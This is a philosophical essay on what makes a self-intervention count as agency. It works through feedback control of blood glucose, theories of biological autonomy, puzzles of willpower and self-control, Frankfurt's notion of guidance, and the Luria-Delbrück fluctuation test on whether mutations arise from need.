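Feedback control means holding a variable near a target by measuring its deviation and acting against it. The unrolled model of glucose and insulin already does this, halving the excess at each step. It is easier to compare with other controllers if *d* stands for how far glucose is above its target, in millimoles per litre (one is about 18 milligrams per decilitre), and *i* for the insulin above its resting level, in units that each remove one millimole per litre in a single step:

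- *i*<sub>t</sub> = *d*<sub>t</sub>/2
- *d*<sub>t+1</sub> = *d*<sub>t</sub> − *i*<sub>t</sub>

If a meal lifts glucose 4 above the target, *d* runs 4, 2, 1, 0.5. Now suppose a drug stops the beta-cells from responding, so that insulin stays at its resting level. This is do(*i* = 0), and *d* runs 4, 4, 4, 4. The comparison shows that the insulin response brought glucose down in the first case. (In a real body some glucose would leave the blood anyway.)

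A fixed schedule could produce the same numbers after this meal by releasing 2 units, then 1, then 0.5. But the loop halves the deviation each time, whatever its starting size, and the schedule would not. After a meal that raised glucose by 6, the schedule would give deviations of 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, leaving glucose too high. After a snack that raised it by 2, the deviations would be 2, 0, −1 and −1.5. With a target of 5, that last deviation means a glucose level of 3.5, which is low enough to be a problem.

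This suggests a criterion: a self-intervention is agency if the system measures how far one of its states is from a target and acts to close the gap. The criterion has a rationale, because what the system does depends on how things are going. It also does fairly well on the usual cases. Glucose regulation passes, and so, roughly, does a smoker who notices her craving growing and tries harder. The reagents that edit a genome fail, because they don't check the result and correct it. (DNA repair, which responds to damage and removes it, seems to pass.)

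But a thermostat also meets this criterion. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off, yet hardly anyone thinks the house is doing something to itself. If we say that thermostats have a little agency, the word no longer separates what something does from what happens in it, which was the purpose of the criterion.

The thermostat is arguably a better example of feedback control than the pancreas. In a standard account by the physiologist Harold Modell and his co-authors, a feedback loop needs something that sets the target range, a sensor, a detector that compares the sensor's reading with that range, a controller and an effector. All of these can be identified in a heating system. In the body, according to Bich and colleagues, liver and muscle are effectors, and the pancreas and the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain) both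 sense and control. But physiologists only infer that the detector is somewhere in the pancreas, and it is highly debatable whether any part of the body records a target. Blood sugar can also stay steady without a target, if it settles at a level where the amount of glucose entering the blood equals the amount leaving it. Blood sugar is also less steady than textbooks suggest. Continuous monitors show that people with normal results on standard tests may spend a significant part of their time at prediabetic or even diabetic levels.

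### Three controllers of one variable

A pancreas, an automated insulin pump and a person with a syringe can all control blood glucose. The pump takes readings every few minutes from a sensor under the skin, and a program calculates how much insulin to deliver. The person measures her glucose with a meter, calculates a dose and injects it. The two equations above describe all three, with different numbers and longer or shorter time steps. The test with do(*i* = 0) gives the same result whether we block the beta-cells, switch off the pump or leave the syringe in its box. So a causal model of the loop alone can't show whose agency, if anyone's, is involved.

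The injection is the woman's own act. She knows what it is for, and she can refuse it. She can also change her target, for instance by letting her glucose run a little high before a long drive.

With the pump, she exercises her agency mostly by choosing it, wearing it and keeping it filled. If it delivers a unit of insulin while she sleeps, that dose is a result of things she did, but delivering it isn't another thing she does. In this respect the pump resembles the locked drawer of cigarettes. The pump's designers exercised their agency too, and if a fault in their program causes an overdose, we hold them responsible and don't say that she misjudged her insulin.

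Nobody chose the pancreas or set its target for blood sugar, although natural selection may explain why it works as it does. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's terms, a mechanism inside the woman guides insulin release, while she herself guides the injection. If insulin release is still something the organism does, that must be because of how the feedback loop belongs to the organism, since the thermostat has a feedback loop too.

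### A goal of its own

Theorists of biological autonomy offer such a reason. People build a thermostat to keep a room at some temperature, so a deviation is an error by their standards. Bich and colleagues argue that an organism keeps a variable steady only insofar as this helps it stay alive, and that it will depart from the usual value when circumstances require, as in a fever.

They explain this in terms of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process but isn't altered by it over the time in question. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction, and a blood vessel directs the flow of blood. In an organism the constraints maintain one another, an arrangement they call closure. The gut, the blood vessels and the liver all control where glucose goes, and all need glucose to survive. A thermostat differs because the heat it controls doesn't rebuild it.

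In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn this idea into three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal agency.

The first is individuality. The system must define its own boundary with its surroundings, rather than depend on an observer to draw it. It does this by being a network of processes that each depend on at least one other, enable at least one other, and would run down without the rest.

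They call the second condition interactional asymmetry: the system must be an active source of its dealings with the environment. It is tempting to spell this out as supplying the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does nearly all the work. Nor is it enough to ask whether changes in the system statistically predict changes around it. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it differ physically only for a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues appeal to modulation instead:

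- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

In the first two equations, the system *S* and its environment *E* affect each other symmetrically under a set of conditions *Q*. The third equation holds only during certain intervals *T*, when the system changes some of those conditions. By pushing off, the diver replaces the conditions of standing on rock with those of free fall, and gravity then causes the descent.

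The third condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate this interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. In living things, the basic norm comes from what they need to stay alive. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't serve any norm of hers, so they aren't actions. Conversely, when a cat warms her kitten or a doctor operates on a patient, the result is good by the standards of the kitten or the patient, but the cat or the doctor brings it about.

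The woman who injects insulin meets all three conditions. If a nurse injects her while she is unconscious, the insulin serves the same need, but the nurse is the one who acts. A thermostat meets neither the individuality condition nor the normativity condition.

The automated pump is harder to classify. It sustains her metabolism, and it would soon stop if she didn't charge and refill it. Read literally, the first condition could therefore allow the pump's activity to count as one of the processes that make her up. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of tools open. Bich and colleagues' model of glucose regulation would exclude the pump, because the system's own metabolism produces every part that acts as a constraint in the model. But this seems a poor reason to deny that the pump's doses are hers, since her body doesn't make the syringe either, and the injection is the clearest action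 of the three.

### Regulation without agency

Insulin release is a borderline case for the second condition, because insulin mostly changes what the body does with glucose it has already absorbed. In their book on the theory of autonomy, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio also define agency as the interactive side of an organism's self-maintenance. On their account, a minimal agent controls its exchanges with the environment to maintain itself. A more capable agent, which they call adaptive, can also modify its own organisation when conditions change, but the modification counts as part of its agency only if it affects those exchanges. By these definitions, a rabbit acts when it forages, while its pancreas's response to the meal is only regulation.

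Regulation is still a substantial achievement on this theory. More glucose in the blood speeds up the reactions that use and store it, so the network of reactions absorbs small disturbances without any help. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, call this dynamic stability. They reserve "regulation" for control by a dedicated subsystem that modulates the basic network and works partly independently of it. *Regulation in ecological systems* extracts five marks from their account:

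- The organism produces the regulating subsystem itself.
- The subsystem works on a different scale from the processes it regulates and has different chemical requirements.
- Specific changes inside or outside the organism set it off, not a change in the amounts of its own components.
- It shifts the organism from one available metabolic regime to another.
- The new regime can cope with the new conditions.

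The glucose system fits this list well. Insulin and glucagon modulate the enzymes and transporters that transform glucose, rather than transforming it themselves, so Bich and colleagues class them as second-order constraints. There are higher orders too, because seeing or eating food affects the hormones, and insulin restrains the alpha-cells. This last link helps explain a feature of type 1 diabetes that a simple loop would miss: glucagon can rise when glucose is already high, because losing the beta-cells removes one of the restraints on the alpha-cells.

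An automated pump lacks the first mark. So although all three controllers do the same job, only the pancreas regulates in this biological sense, only the woman acts, and the pump on its own does neither.

Barandiaran and colleagues give a second reason to doubt that the pancreas's regulation of blood sugar is something the organism does. They think an agent must modulate its interactions as a whole, because a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's current state works like an outside constraint. But under the 2015 paper's definition, regulation requires a dedicated subsystem. So the better an organ fits that definition, the less its activity looks like the whole organism's.

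This second reason is probably weak, because it also counts against the bacterium, the theory's favourite example of an agent. On the classical model, the receptors and signalling proteins that steer a bacterium towards food work independently of its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues' own example is a bacterium whose swimming does depend on its metabolism, which avoids part of the difficulty. But the pancreas isn't isolated either, since the nervous system, gut, fat and muscle all influence what it releases. Reflexes raise the same problem, and Barandiaran and colleagues admit that they don't know what to say about them.

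The remaining test is whether the intervention has effects across the organism's boundary, which gives a definite answer but explains little. Sweating changes an organism's exchange of heat and water with its surroundings and helps keep it alive, so it should count as agency where insulin release doesn't, even though a person decides to do neither. The theory is meant to explain how organisms deal with the world around them, so its definition excludes purely internal self-intervention. Its account of goals is more useful here. It explains why a steady glucose level matters to the organism, while a steady room temperature doesn't matter to a thermostat. This difference may be why we feel that the organism is doing something when it regulates its blood sugar. But DNA repair also serves the goal of staying alive, so the account gives no more reason to count glucose regulation as agency than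 to count DNA repair.

### Agency in increments

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea don't treat being internal as an obstacle to agency. They start from two signs of goal-directedness: persistence, or returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, or reaching that course from different starting points. The toy loop has both. They think goal-directed behaviour always needs guidance from a larger structure, or "field", that surrounds the thing it guides. A dung beetle, for example, uses the polarised light of the sky to walk in a straight line away from a dung pile, and it gets lost if experimenters fit it with a shield that blocks its view upwards.

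When the field lies outside the organism, as the light does, the behaviour is goal-directed but to that extent not the organism's own. The organism directs itself, and so has agency, when both the field and what it guides are inside it. Blood sugar regulation seems to fit, because glucose and insulin in the blood surround the cells that respond to them. Babcock and McShea say that each homeostatic mechanism adds to an animal's agency, as long as it is somewhat independent of the others. More mechanisms and deeper nesting generally mean more agency, and human decision-making ranks far above the rest.

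This account ranks insulin release and injection sensibly. The pancreas contributes a little agency and the woman's deliberate dosing contributes much more, which would explain why the intuition is weak in one case and strong in the other. Surprisingly, the account also implies that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotation directs the eye and the eye wall within it, and that a bacterium has more agency when it wanders aimlessly than when it follows a trail of food, because the trail partly controls its movement. Babcock and McShea accept both results, and add that organisms do best by giving up some of their agency to the environment.

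The origin of the woman's diabetes is a harder case for Babcock and McShea. In type 1 diabetes, a person's immune cells usually destroy her beta-cells, persistently and in response to signals inside her body. The attack therefore seems to add to her agency even as it removes what her pancreas contributed. The difficulty is that the attack happened to her, and nobody would say she did it. Replying that more agency isn't always good doesn't help much, because that addresses only the harm. Adding up internal control can't separate what she does from what happens to her. It can't separate glucose from the genome either, since Babcock and McShea count growth and repair among the internal systems that direct themselves.

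### Does the goal have to make a difference of its own?

All of these accounts describe goals in terms of mechanisms, and some theorists think this leaves goals with no causal role. In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami borrow the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If a process in his brain is enough to cause the climb, his wanting seems superfluous. They therefore propose a "participation criterion", which requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't. They add the stricter requirement that the difference not rest on physiology that already has a sufficient explanation in its own terms.

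In their view, two theories of how goals arise from physics and chemistry fail this test. One, which Rod Swenson defends, identifies the goal of living things with a supposed universal tendency to produce entropy as fast as possible, so the goal has no role of its own. The other, Terrence Deacon's, is based on the "autogen", a hypothetical system in which a set of chemical reactions and the self-assembly of a shell each keep the other from running to completion. Chemistry accounts for everything the autogen does, whether or not we say it has a goal.

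The glucose loop would fail the stricter demand in the same way. The series is 4, 2, 1, 0.5 with control and 4, 4, 4, 4 without it, so the difference is measurable. But the two equations explain that difference completely.

Froese and colleagues suggest that goals appear as extra unpredictability. On their irruption theory, an organism's goals affect its body in a way that no measurement of the body can explain, so the effect looks like noise, which the organism amplifies and channels into suitable behaviour. They describe the theory's application to energy and entropy as speculative. In the glucose loop, one might look for a series such as 4, 2.3, 0.8, 0.6, with more scatter than the physiology predicts. But an unrecorded snack or a noisy sensor would produce the same scatter. To attribute the scatter to a goal, one would have to show that it increases when the goal is present and nothing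 else has changed, and it isn't clear how anyone could remove the pancreas's goal without changing its physiology.

The stricter demand also seems too strong. Turning a thermostat from 20 degrees to 25 makes an obvious difference to the room, and nobody concludes that the setting has no effect because the wiring explains how it works. Froese and colleagues would answer that identifying a goal with a physical factor is one step away from eliminating it, but the concentration of insulin has effects although it consists only of molecules, and a goal could too. The weaker demand, for some measurable difference, is reasonable, but holding insulin at its resting level shows only that a controller is at work, and a similar test would show the same of a thermostat. It would be more informative to find out what each controller does if insulin starts to raise glucose instead of lowering it.

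## What makes self-control the agent's own doing?

Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain how resisting a temptation is even possible. People decide to resist temptation but not to release insulin, so self-control ought to be an easy self-intervention to attribute to a person.

*How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada, 2012) describes Sally, who is on a diet and out to dinner when the dessert cart arrives. At that moment, she most wants a slice of key lime pie. According to a principle that philosophers call the Law of Desire, someone who most wants to do a thing and believes she is free to do it will do it if she does anything intentionally. So Sally will eat the pie, and she won't even try to resist. If she instead wanted to keep to her diet more than she wanted the pie, she would keep to it without needing willpower.

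This puzzle is about synchronic self-control, in which someone regulates a desire while she has it. Diachronic self-control, in which she acts in advance to regulate a desire she expects to have later, doesn't raise the same problem. At noon, when she isn't hungry, Sally most wants to keep to her diet, so she can ask a friend to lock the fridge that evening without acting against her strongest desire.

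### What weakens the craving?

Suppose Sally's desire for the pie has a strength of 8 and her desire to keep to her diet has a strength of 5, on an invented scale. She will eat the pie unless something reduces the strength of the first desire to below 5. Philosophers have proposed at least three causes that could reduce it, and they disagree about whether Sally is acting when the cause operates.

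Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith think the cause is a thought that comes to her unbidden. In their example, Frog and Toad are eating cookies when they find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat that will curdle in their stomachs. The picture weakens their desire for cookies, and they stop eating. They can't have summoned it on purpose, because they would have had to want to do that more than they wanted to go on eating, which raises the same puzzle again. They may simply be disposed to have such thoughts, or they may have trained themselves to. Kennett and Smith conclude that all synchronic self-control is "non-actional", meaning that it consists of things that happen in a person's mind, not things she does.

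This surely describes some of the ways people stay in control. But Sripada objects that it doesn't fit willpower, which people choose to exert, often while urging themselves on and feeling the effort. People can usually feel the difference between daydreaming and adding two large numbers, so if resisting is passive, we need to explain why it feels so active. And if Frog trained himself to think of fat, he did act, but during the training, which makes this a case of diachronic self-control.

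Mele (1998) replies to Kennett and Smith that a person can resist by acting, even at the moment of temptation. In one example, Ian is watching golf on television when he thinks he should be painting the shed. He can't do both at once, but he can order himself to get up while he watches. Suppose his desire to watch has a strength of 8 and his desire to paint 5, while his desire to give himself the order has a strength of 2 and his desire not to, 1. He then keeps watching and also gives the order. If the order cuts his desire to watch to 4, he goes and paints the shed.

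Mele argues that a desire doesn't always pass its full strength on to whatever would serve it. So Ian can want to watch golf without wanting as strongly to keep quiet, even though the order threatens his viewing. He may be thinking of how a freshly painted shed would surprise his wife, and hardly at all about his reasons for not giving the order. Sripada finds this odd, because vivid images and narrow attention kept Ian on the couch to begin with, and we usually think of willpower as taking more into account.

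Sripada also thinks there is a stronger kind of willpower that an order to oneself can't explain. Mike, who has been terrified of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child, is visiting his boss when her Labrador starts pawing at his legs. He wants to run more than anything, but he stays on the sofa for several minutes, until his boss takes the dog away. On Mele's view, Mike would have to begin fleeing, if only by tensing his muscles, and then order himself to stay. Sripada says that Mike may never begin to flee, though he wants to the whole time. A defender of the Law of Desire could answer that Mike must have wanted to stay more, because he stayed. But if whatever people do counts as proof of what they most wanted, the law can't be wrong and explains nothing. Testing the law requires another measure of a desire's strength, such as how much it captures attention.

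### A divided mind

Sripada's own solution divides the mind into two systems that produce desires. The deliberative system weighs reasons and reaches a judgment about what to do. The emotional system quickly and automatically produces desires such as fears and cravings, which often persist after the person judges them misplaced. Only the deliberative system can exert willpower, and only its motives count for or against doing so.

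Sally's craving, which has a strength of 8, therefore does not affect whether she tries to resist. If her desire to keep to her diet has a strength of 5 and her dislike of effort a strength of 3, she will try. If her willpower can block 4 units of the craving, only the remaining 4 affect her behaviour. Her desire to keep to her diet is stronger than that, so she keeps to it, even though she craves the pie as much as ever.

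People can resist a desire in several ways. A gambler can weaken his desire to gamble by picturing the casino as a smoky dungeon, while someone with an itch can refuse to scratch without trying to weaken the desire. To study willpower, psychologists have people keep one arm in very cold water for as long as they can bear it.

The craving can still affect what happens. If Sally has skipped breakfast and lunch, the craving may be too strong for her willpower. She may also decide not to resist because she expects to fail. In that case, her dislike of futile effort stops her from trying, and the craving is only what she would have tried to resist.

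Sripada argues that willpower can help the desire to diet win without making it the stronger desire. Calling it stronger would be like crediting a forklift driver's desire with the power to lift the load, when the desire only makes him press the button and the machine does the lifting. Suppose that on Tuesday someone slips Sally a pill that damages the brain circuits she uses to restrain herself. The circuits now hold back only 2 units of the craving, so it wins by 6 to 5, even though her desire to diet and her effort are as strong as they were on Monday. In a causal model, the pill would be an intervention on her capacity for restraint that leaves both desires unchanged, which is a good reason to give restraint its own variable.

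Dividing the mind remains a controversial solution. Altehenger (2021), in *The Mismatch Problem*, argues that it succeeds where Mele's approach fails. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) also divides the mind into several systems, drawing on computational models and evidence from neuroscience, but argues that synchronic self-control is impossible in such a mind. So dividing the mind isn't enough to solve the puzzle. The solution also requires that cravings play no part in deciding whether to exert willpower, which is a claim about how brains work and could be false. Sripada (2020) has since tried to base his account on research in cognitive science by breaking self-control down into elementary actions that keep emotions and cravings from taking effect.

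### Whose willpower is it?

If one part of Sally's mind restrains another, why say that Sally did it? Being part of her isn't enough, since her pancreas is part of her too. Sripada replies that nearly every action comes from only part of a mind, because nobody can bring everything she cares about to bear on each choice. He thinks that what someone does belongs to her if it reflects something she cares about or values. When a selfish man forgets his wife's birthday, some part of his memory has failed, but we attribute the forgetting to him rather than his memory because it reflects how little he cares.

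This criterion distinguishes willpower from insulin release, since a pancreas would release the same insulin whatever its owner cared about. But reflecting what someone cares about isn't enough for agency. The selfish man's forgetting reflects what he cares about, but he didn't set out to forget. And if Sally cares about pleasure as well as health, eating the pie would be as much her own doing as resisting it. That may be right, but then the criterion can't explain why resisting seems to involve more agency than giving in.

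Koi (2021), in *An Access Theory of Self-Control*, defines self-control as whatever a person does to bring her behaviour into line with her intention when other motives compete with it. Self-control in this sense doesn't have to serve her better judgment. In an example from Mele, a teenager under pressure from friends may need self-control to go through with a petty crime that he thinks is wrong. Someone who doesn't care whether he does the laundry or the dishes first may also need self-control to finish whichever he started. People can control themselves by suppressing an impulse or rehearsing their reasons, but also by changing their surroundings or getting help from others. Not everyone can use every method. People with ADHD may find it hard to rely on suppressing impulses, for example, and a lack of money can rule out changing one's surroundings.

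On this definition, asking a friend to lock the fridge is self-control as much as refusing the pie is, and many philosophers, psychologists and economists would agree. *Will-powered* (2022) suggests that willpower may be distorting their intuitions, because people usually need it to carry out their plans for avoiding temptation. Sally may have to overcome some reluctance before she asks her friend, and her request may seem like self-control because of that effort. The paper develops a method for separating willpower from planning, and according to its subtitle, resisting in the moment is "the difference maker for self-control".

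Studies of how self-controlled people fare don't settle this. In a cohort study that Koi cites, Moffitt and colleagues found that self-control in childhood predicts health, finances, substance dependence and criminal offending. But children with good self-control might do better because they resist more temptations or because they arrange to meet fewer. And even if asking a friend was too easy for Sally to count as self-control, she still acted when she asked.

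### Guidance without doing anything

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt distinguishes actions from other movements by what happens during the movement, not by what came before it. On his view, a movement is purposive if some mechanism is ready to correct it when something threatens to throw it off course, but it is an action only if the agent guides it. A person's pupils move purposively when they widen and narrow to suit the light. A mechanism inside her guides them, whereas she herself guides her hand when she reaches for a cup.

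A person can guide something without interfering with it. Frankfurt imagined a driver coasting downhill, content with her speed and direction. She doesn't brake or turn the wheel, but she is still guiding the car because she would step in if it began to drift.

A causal model can represent this readiness. Let *D* be the car's drift from its lane, in metres, and let the driver's steering correction be *S* = −*D* if she is awake and *S* = 0 if she is asleep. As long as *D* is zero, *S* is zero in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the car coast. But if a gust of wind pushes the car half a metre to the right, she steers half a metre back if she is awake. If she is asleep, the car continues into the ditch. The model represents her guidance by the equation for *S*, which we can discover only by disturbing the car.

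Yair Levy and Steward have developed the idea. Levy requires that the agent be able to stop or continue the movement intentionally. Steward, who thinks of action as control by the whole animal, says that a dancer who doesn't attend to each step is still acting, because the dancer could alter or stop any movement at any moment.

### The objection from breathing

*Agentially Controlled Action* argues that being able to intervene in a process isn't the same as controlling it. Its main example is breathing, which the brainstem regulates automatically, mostly in response to carbon dioxide in the blood. A person can take over whenever she likes, and if her oxygen runs low after a sprint, she feels out of breath and breathes deeply on purpose. She therefore stands ready to correct her breathing, just as the driver stands ready to correct the car. On Frankfurt's criterion, every breath would be her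 action. Yet philosophers on both sides of this debate use ordinary breathing as a standard example of something a person doesn't do.

Other consequences are stranger. Someone who is sound asleep might count as acting all night, because breathing trouble sometimes wakes people up and they then take control. Someone who has nearly drowned temporarily can't override her breathing, so her breathing would be a lifelong action that paused only then.

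Levy and Ezio Di Nucci, who also defends a version of Frankfurt's view, have pointed out that our control over such movements is limited. Nobody can hold her breath for long before a reflex takes over. But this reply doesn't cover swallowing, which still isn't an action when we do it without noticing, even though some people who fear swallowing avoid it for long stretches. Nor does it cover posture, which a determined person could control indefinitely.

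Perhaps the agent must also be aware that she can step in. Requiring her to think about this while she acts is too strict, because a driver who changes gear rarely thinks about how she would correct a slip. But if she only needs to be able to think about it, breathing qualifies again.

*Agentially Controlled Action* instead defends a "causal control" view, on which an agent controls a movement only while she actually influences it, through many small acts of attention and decision. Brain areas involved in voluntary movement stay active throughout a deliberate breath, whereas the brainstem controls ordinary breathing. On this view, the coasting driver is in control because she watches the road, predicts where the car is going and keeps deciding to leave the wheel alone. If she shut her eyes or became lost in thought about an argument at work, she would no longer be in control.

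The breathing objection shows that a capacity to step in is not enough. The alternative is less convincing about the driver. Watching the road changes what she knows, but it doesn't move the car, so she still has no influence on its path. Her watching instead maintains her capacity to correct the car. A driver whose mind has wandered but who would brake for a red light is also hard to classify, since most people would say that she is driving, though badly.

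Another way to separate driving from breathing may be to disable the agent's contribution and see whether the regulation fails. If a driver falls asleep, nothing keeps the car on the road, whereas the brainstem keeps a sleeping person's breathing steady. But this test has the same weakness as the gene experiments in which a backup hides what the first gene does. A car with a system that keeps it in its lane whenever the driver lets go will stay there when she falls asleep, even though she was steering until then. To detect her contribution, one would have to switch off the backup first.

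### Causes that take the wrong route

Frankfurt's approach was partly a response to the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson made influential. On this theory, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as an intention or a belief and a desire, cause it. But Davidson described a case in which this isn't enough. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip, and they caused it to loosen, but the loosening was not his action. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

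The same thing can happen with self-control. Suppose Sally is so anxious to keep to her diet that her hand trembles and she drops the pie on the floor. Her desire to diet has kept her from eating it, but she hasn't resisted anything.

A simple causal model would have the same arrow from the climber's desire to his grip whether he trembles or lets go deliberately, and in both cases he would have kept hold of the rope without the desire. Adding his nerves to the model shows that the routes differ, but every deliberate movement also passes through nerves and muscles, so this doesn't explain why the trembling route is the wrong one. Plausibly, following Frankfurt's idea, it is wrong because the trembling doesn't adjust to the goal. If the rope had caught on the climber's glove, a man who meant to let go would have shaken it free, while a trembling man would have done nothing about it.

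### When someone else intervenes

A causal chain can also run through another person. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and produces the motor impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intends, but as the philosopher John Bishop puts it, how his body moves is wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if she has a policy of always matching his intentions.

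*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) applies this to Derk Pereboom's well-known argument about free will. In it, Professor Plum is about to deliberate over whether to kill Ms White. Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill her. Pereboom says that Plum isn't responsible for the decision, and that an ordinary person whose choices have determining causes isn't responsible either, because there is no relevant difference between the two cases.

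Buckareff thinks there is one, because Plum doesn't even decide. An exercise of intentional agency must begin with an intention that the agent forms from within, in response to reasons. The agent must then use his own capacity to respond to what happens to guide the process until he has carried out the intention. Plum meets the first condition, since he intends to make up his mind, but not the second, because the neuroscientists guide the process towards an outcome they chose. An ordinary person can meet both conditions even if everything he does has a determining cause.

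But outside help doesn't always undermine agency. If brain damage kept Plum from making decisions, an implant that took over from the damaged tissue would restore his agency. Buckareff says neuroscientists who had pledged always to help Plum achieve his own goals would also restore it, although they would share responsibility for his decisions.

The argument is stronger for Peacocke's case than for Plum's. Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces each movement, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists press a button once, before Plum starts to deliberate. Pereboom stipulates that Plum's reasoning still responds to a range of reasons, so Plum might well change his mind if a police officer walked in. By Frankfurt's standard, Plum seems to be guiding his own deliberation, even though others have tampered with its starting point. If the neuroscientists watched him and stood ready to press the button again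 whenever he wavered, it would be much more natural to say that they were guiding his deliberation.

Pereboom also imagines that a machine formed by chance does to Plum what the neuroscientists did. Buckareff allows that a device can break agency as a human manipulator does, because it carries out its designer's intentions by proxy. This machine has no designer, so it has no intentions to carry out. Yet its effects on Plum's brain could be exactly the same, and it is hard to see why the machine's history should settle whether Plum made a decision.

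### Blood sugar and the locked fridge

A woman with diabetes guides her insulin injection, since she notices if the needle slips and changes the dose if she decides to skip dessert. This guidance distinguishes injecting insulin from a pancreas releasing it.

But this works only if guidance requires more than the ability to intervene. Someone with a healthy pancreas who feels shaky can eat a biscuit to correct her blood sugar when her pancreas doesn't. If that ability were enough, her insulin release would be her own action, and buying a glucose meter would make it even more so. On the causal control view, she eats the biscuit, but her pancreas releases the insulin. By contrast, a woman who watches her insulin pump's readings over lunch, ready to override it, is in much the same position as the coasting driver. DNA repair is like the pancreas's insulin release because nobody guides it, and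 when a clinician edits someone's genome, the patient doesn't guide the cutting.

The fridge is a harder case, because guidance can pass from one person to another over the course of a day. Sally guides her request at noon, and her friend guides the locking. By ten in the evening, when Sally is pulling at the door, nothing she is doing keeps it shut. If her friend would hand over the key on request, Sally can still undo the arrangement, but her craving may lead her to do so. If her friend would refuse, the lock works because Sally can't undo it. So although Sally guided the plan, this kind of self-control is most effective when she has least guidance over what happens during the temptation.

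Sally's friend doesn't seem to break Sally's agency in the way that Peacocke's neurophysiologist would. The friend changes what Sally can reach without altering her brain and, like the neuroscientists who had pledged to help, acts for the sake of a goal that Sally chose. If Sally calmly gave up her diet the next morning and the friend kept the key anyway, the friend would be pursuing her own goal. It is harder to say whose goal the friend serves when Sally begs for the key at ten in the evening. Sripada's division of the mind suggests that the friend is siding with Sally's judgment against her craving, provided that Sally's judgment hasn't changed too.

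A friend might instead lock the fridge without being asked, because she thinks Sally eats too much. The evening would go exactly as before, but Sally would have done nothing. A causal model can show the difference if it includes the request, because the helpful friend would have left the fridge open without one, while the meddling friend would lock it regardless.

Even so, it isn't enough that the lock depends on the request. Suppose Sally's friend gets so irritated by the request that she slams the fridge door and jams it. The door is shut because Sally asked, and as she wanted, but through a deviant chain like the climber's. We could tell the helpful friend from the irritated one by changing what Sally asks for. If she had asked for the biscuit cupboard to be locked instead, the helpful friend would have locked it, but the irritated one would still have slammed the fridge.

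## Why does editing one's own genome seem not to be agency?

Varying Sally's request showed which friend was really responding to it. Similarly, we can ask whether an organism's genome would change differently if the organism needed something different. If it wouldn't, nothing in the organism steers the change towards what it needs, which may be why we don't think of the change as something the organism does.

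Editing a genome may also seem not to be agency because nobody can check on the change and correct it. Perhaps it alters the mechanism that produces the agent, whereas someone who resists a cigarette alters a state that she governs. Or perhaps the effects come too late, or only in the organism's descendants. These explanations are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the rest, and each fits some changes to DNA much better than others.

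### Mutation and need

The classic evidence that mutations occur regardless of whether they are needed comes from Luria and Delbrück's *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943). When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die. It often turns cloudy again because a few resistant bacteria have survived and multiplied. Some biologists thought the virus induced the resistance, while others thought a few bacteria had mutated before the virus arrived and the virus killed the rest.

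Testing the survivors can't settle the question, since their descendants are resistant on either view. Luria and Delbrück instead measured how much the number of resistant bacteria varied between separately grown cultures. They started each culture with at most a few hundred bacteria, let it grow to hundreds of millions, and spread it on a plate covered with virus. Then they counted the colonies that appeared.

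If the virus induces resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving when it meets the virus. The number of survivors per culture should then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. But if bacteria mutate while the culture is growing, the number depends on when they mutate. A bacterium that mutates ten divisions before the end leaves 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, resistant descendants, while one that mutates at the end leaves only itself. Early mutations are rare because few bacteria are present to mutate. So most cultures should contain few resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should contain hundreds. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns little but sometimes pays a jackpot.

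They first checked their counting method on ten samples from a single culture. The mean number of resistant bacteria was 16.7 and the variance 15, as expected from random sampling. In one series of 87 separate cultures, the mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. Twenty-nine of the cultures had no resistant bacteria, and four had more than 200. If the virus had induced the resistance, the probability of finding none in a given culture would have been *e*<sup>−28.6</sup>, which is less than one in a trillion.

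Luria and Delbrück also used the empty cultures to estimate the mutation rate. If cultures undergo an average of *m* mutations, a fraction *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> should undergo none. Here that fraction was a third, so *m* was about 1.1. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, which gave a rate of roughly three mutations per billion bacteria per division.

The resistance therefore arose before the virus did anything, so the need for it couldn't have steered the mutation. But this was one kind of resistance in one strain, and Luria and Delbrück left open whether the same was true in general. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, point out that another strain might have given results harder to interpret, because bacteria have other defences against viruses, which biologists discovered later. The virus also killed so quickly that sensitive bacteria had little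 time to respond.

Starving bacteria have more time to mutate, and some biologists have proposed that starvation induces the mutations that relieve it. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* tested one such case with the fluctuation test and two other methods, and found that the useful mutants came from rare events before the stress began. But the question isn't entirely settled. *Mutation and evolution* (2024) argues that biologists should revisit the fluctuation test with new techniques that can measure mutation rates at individual positions in the DNA.

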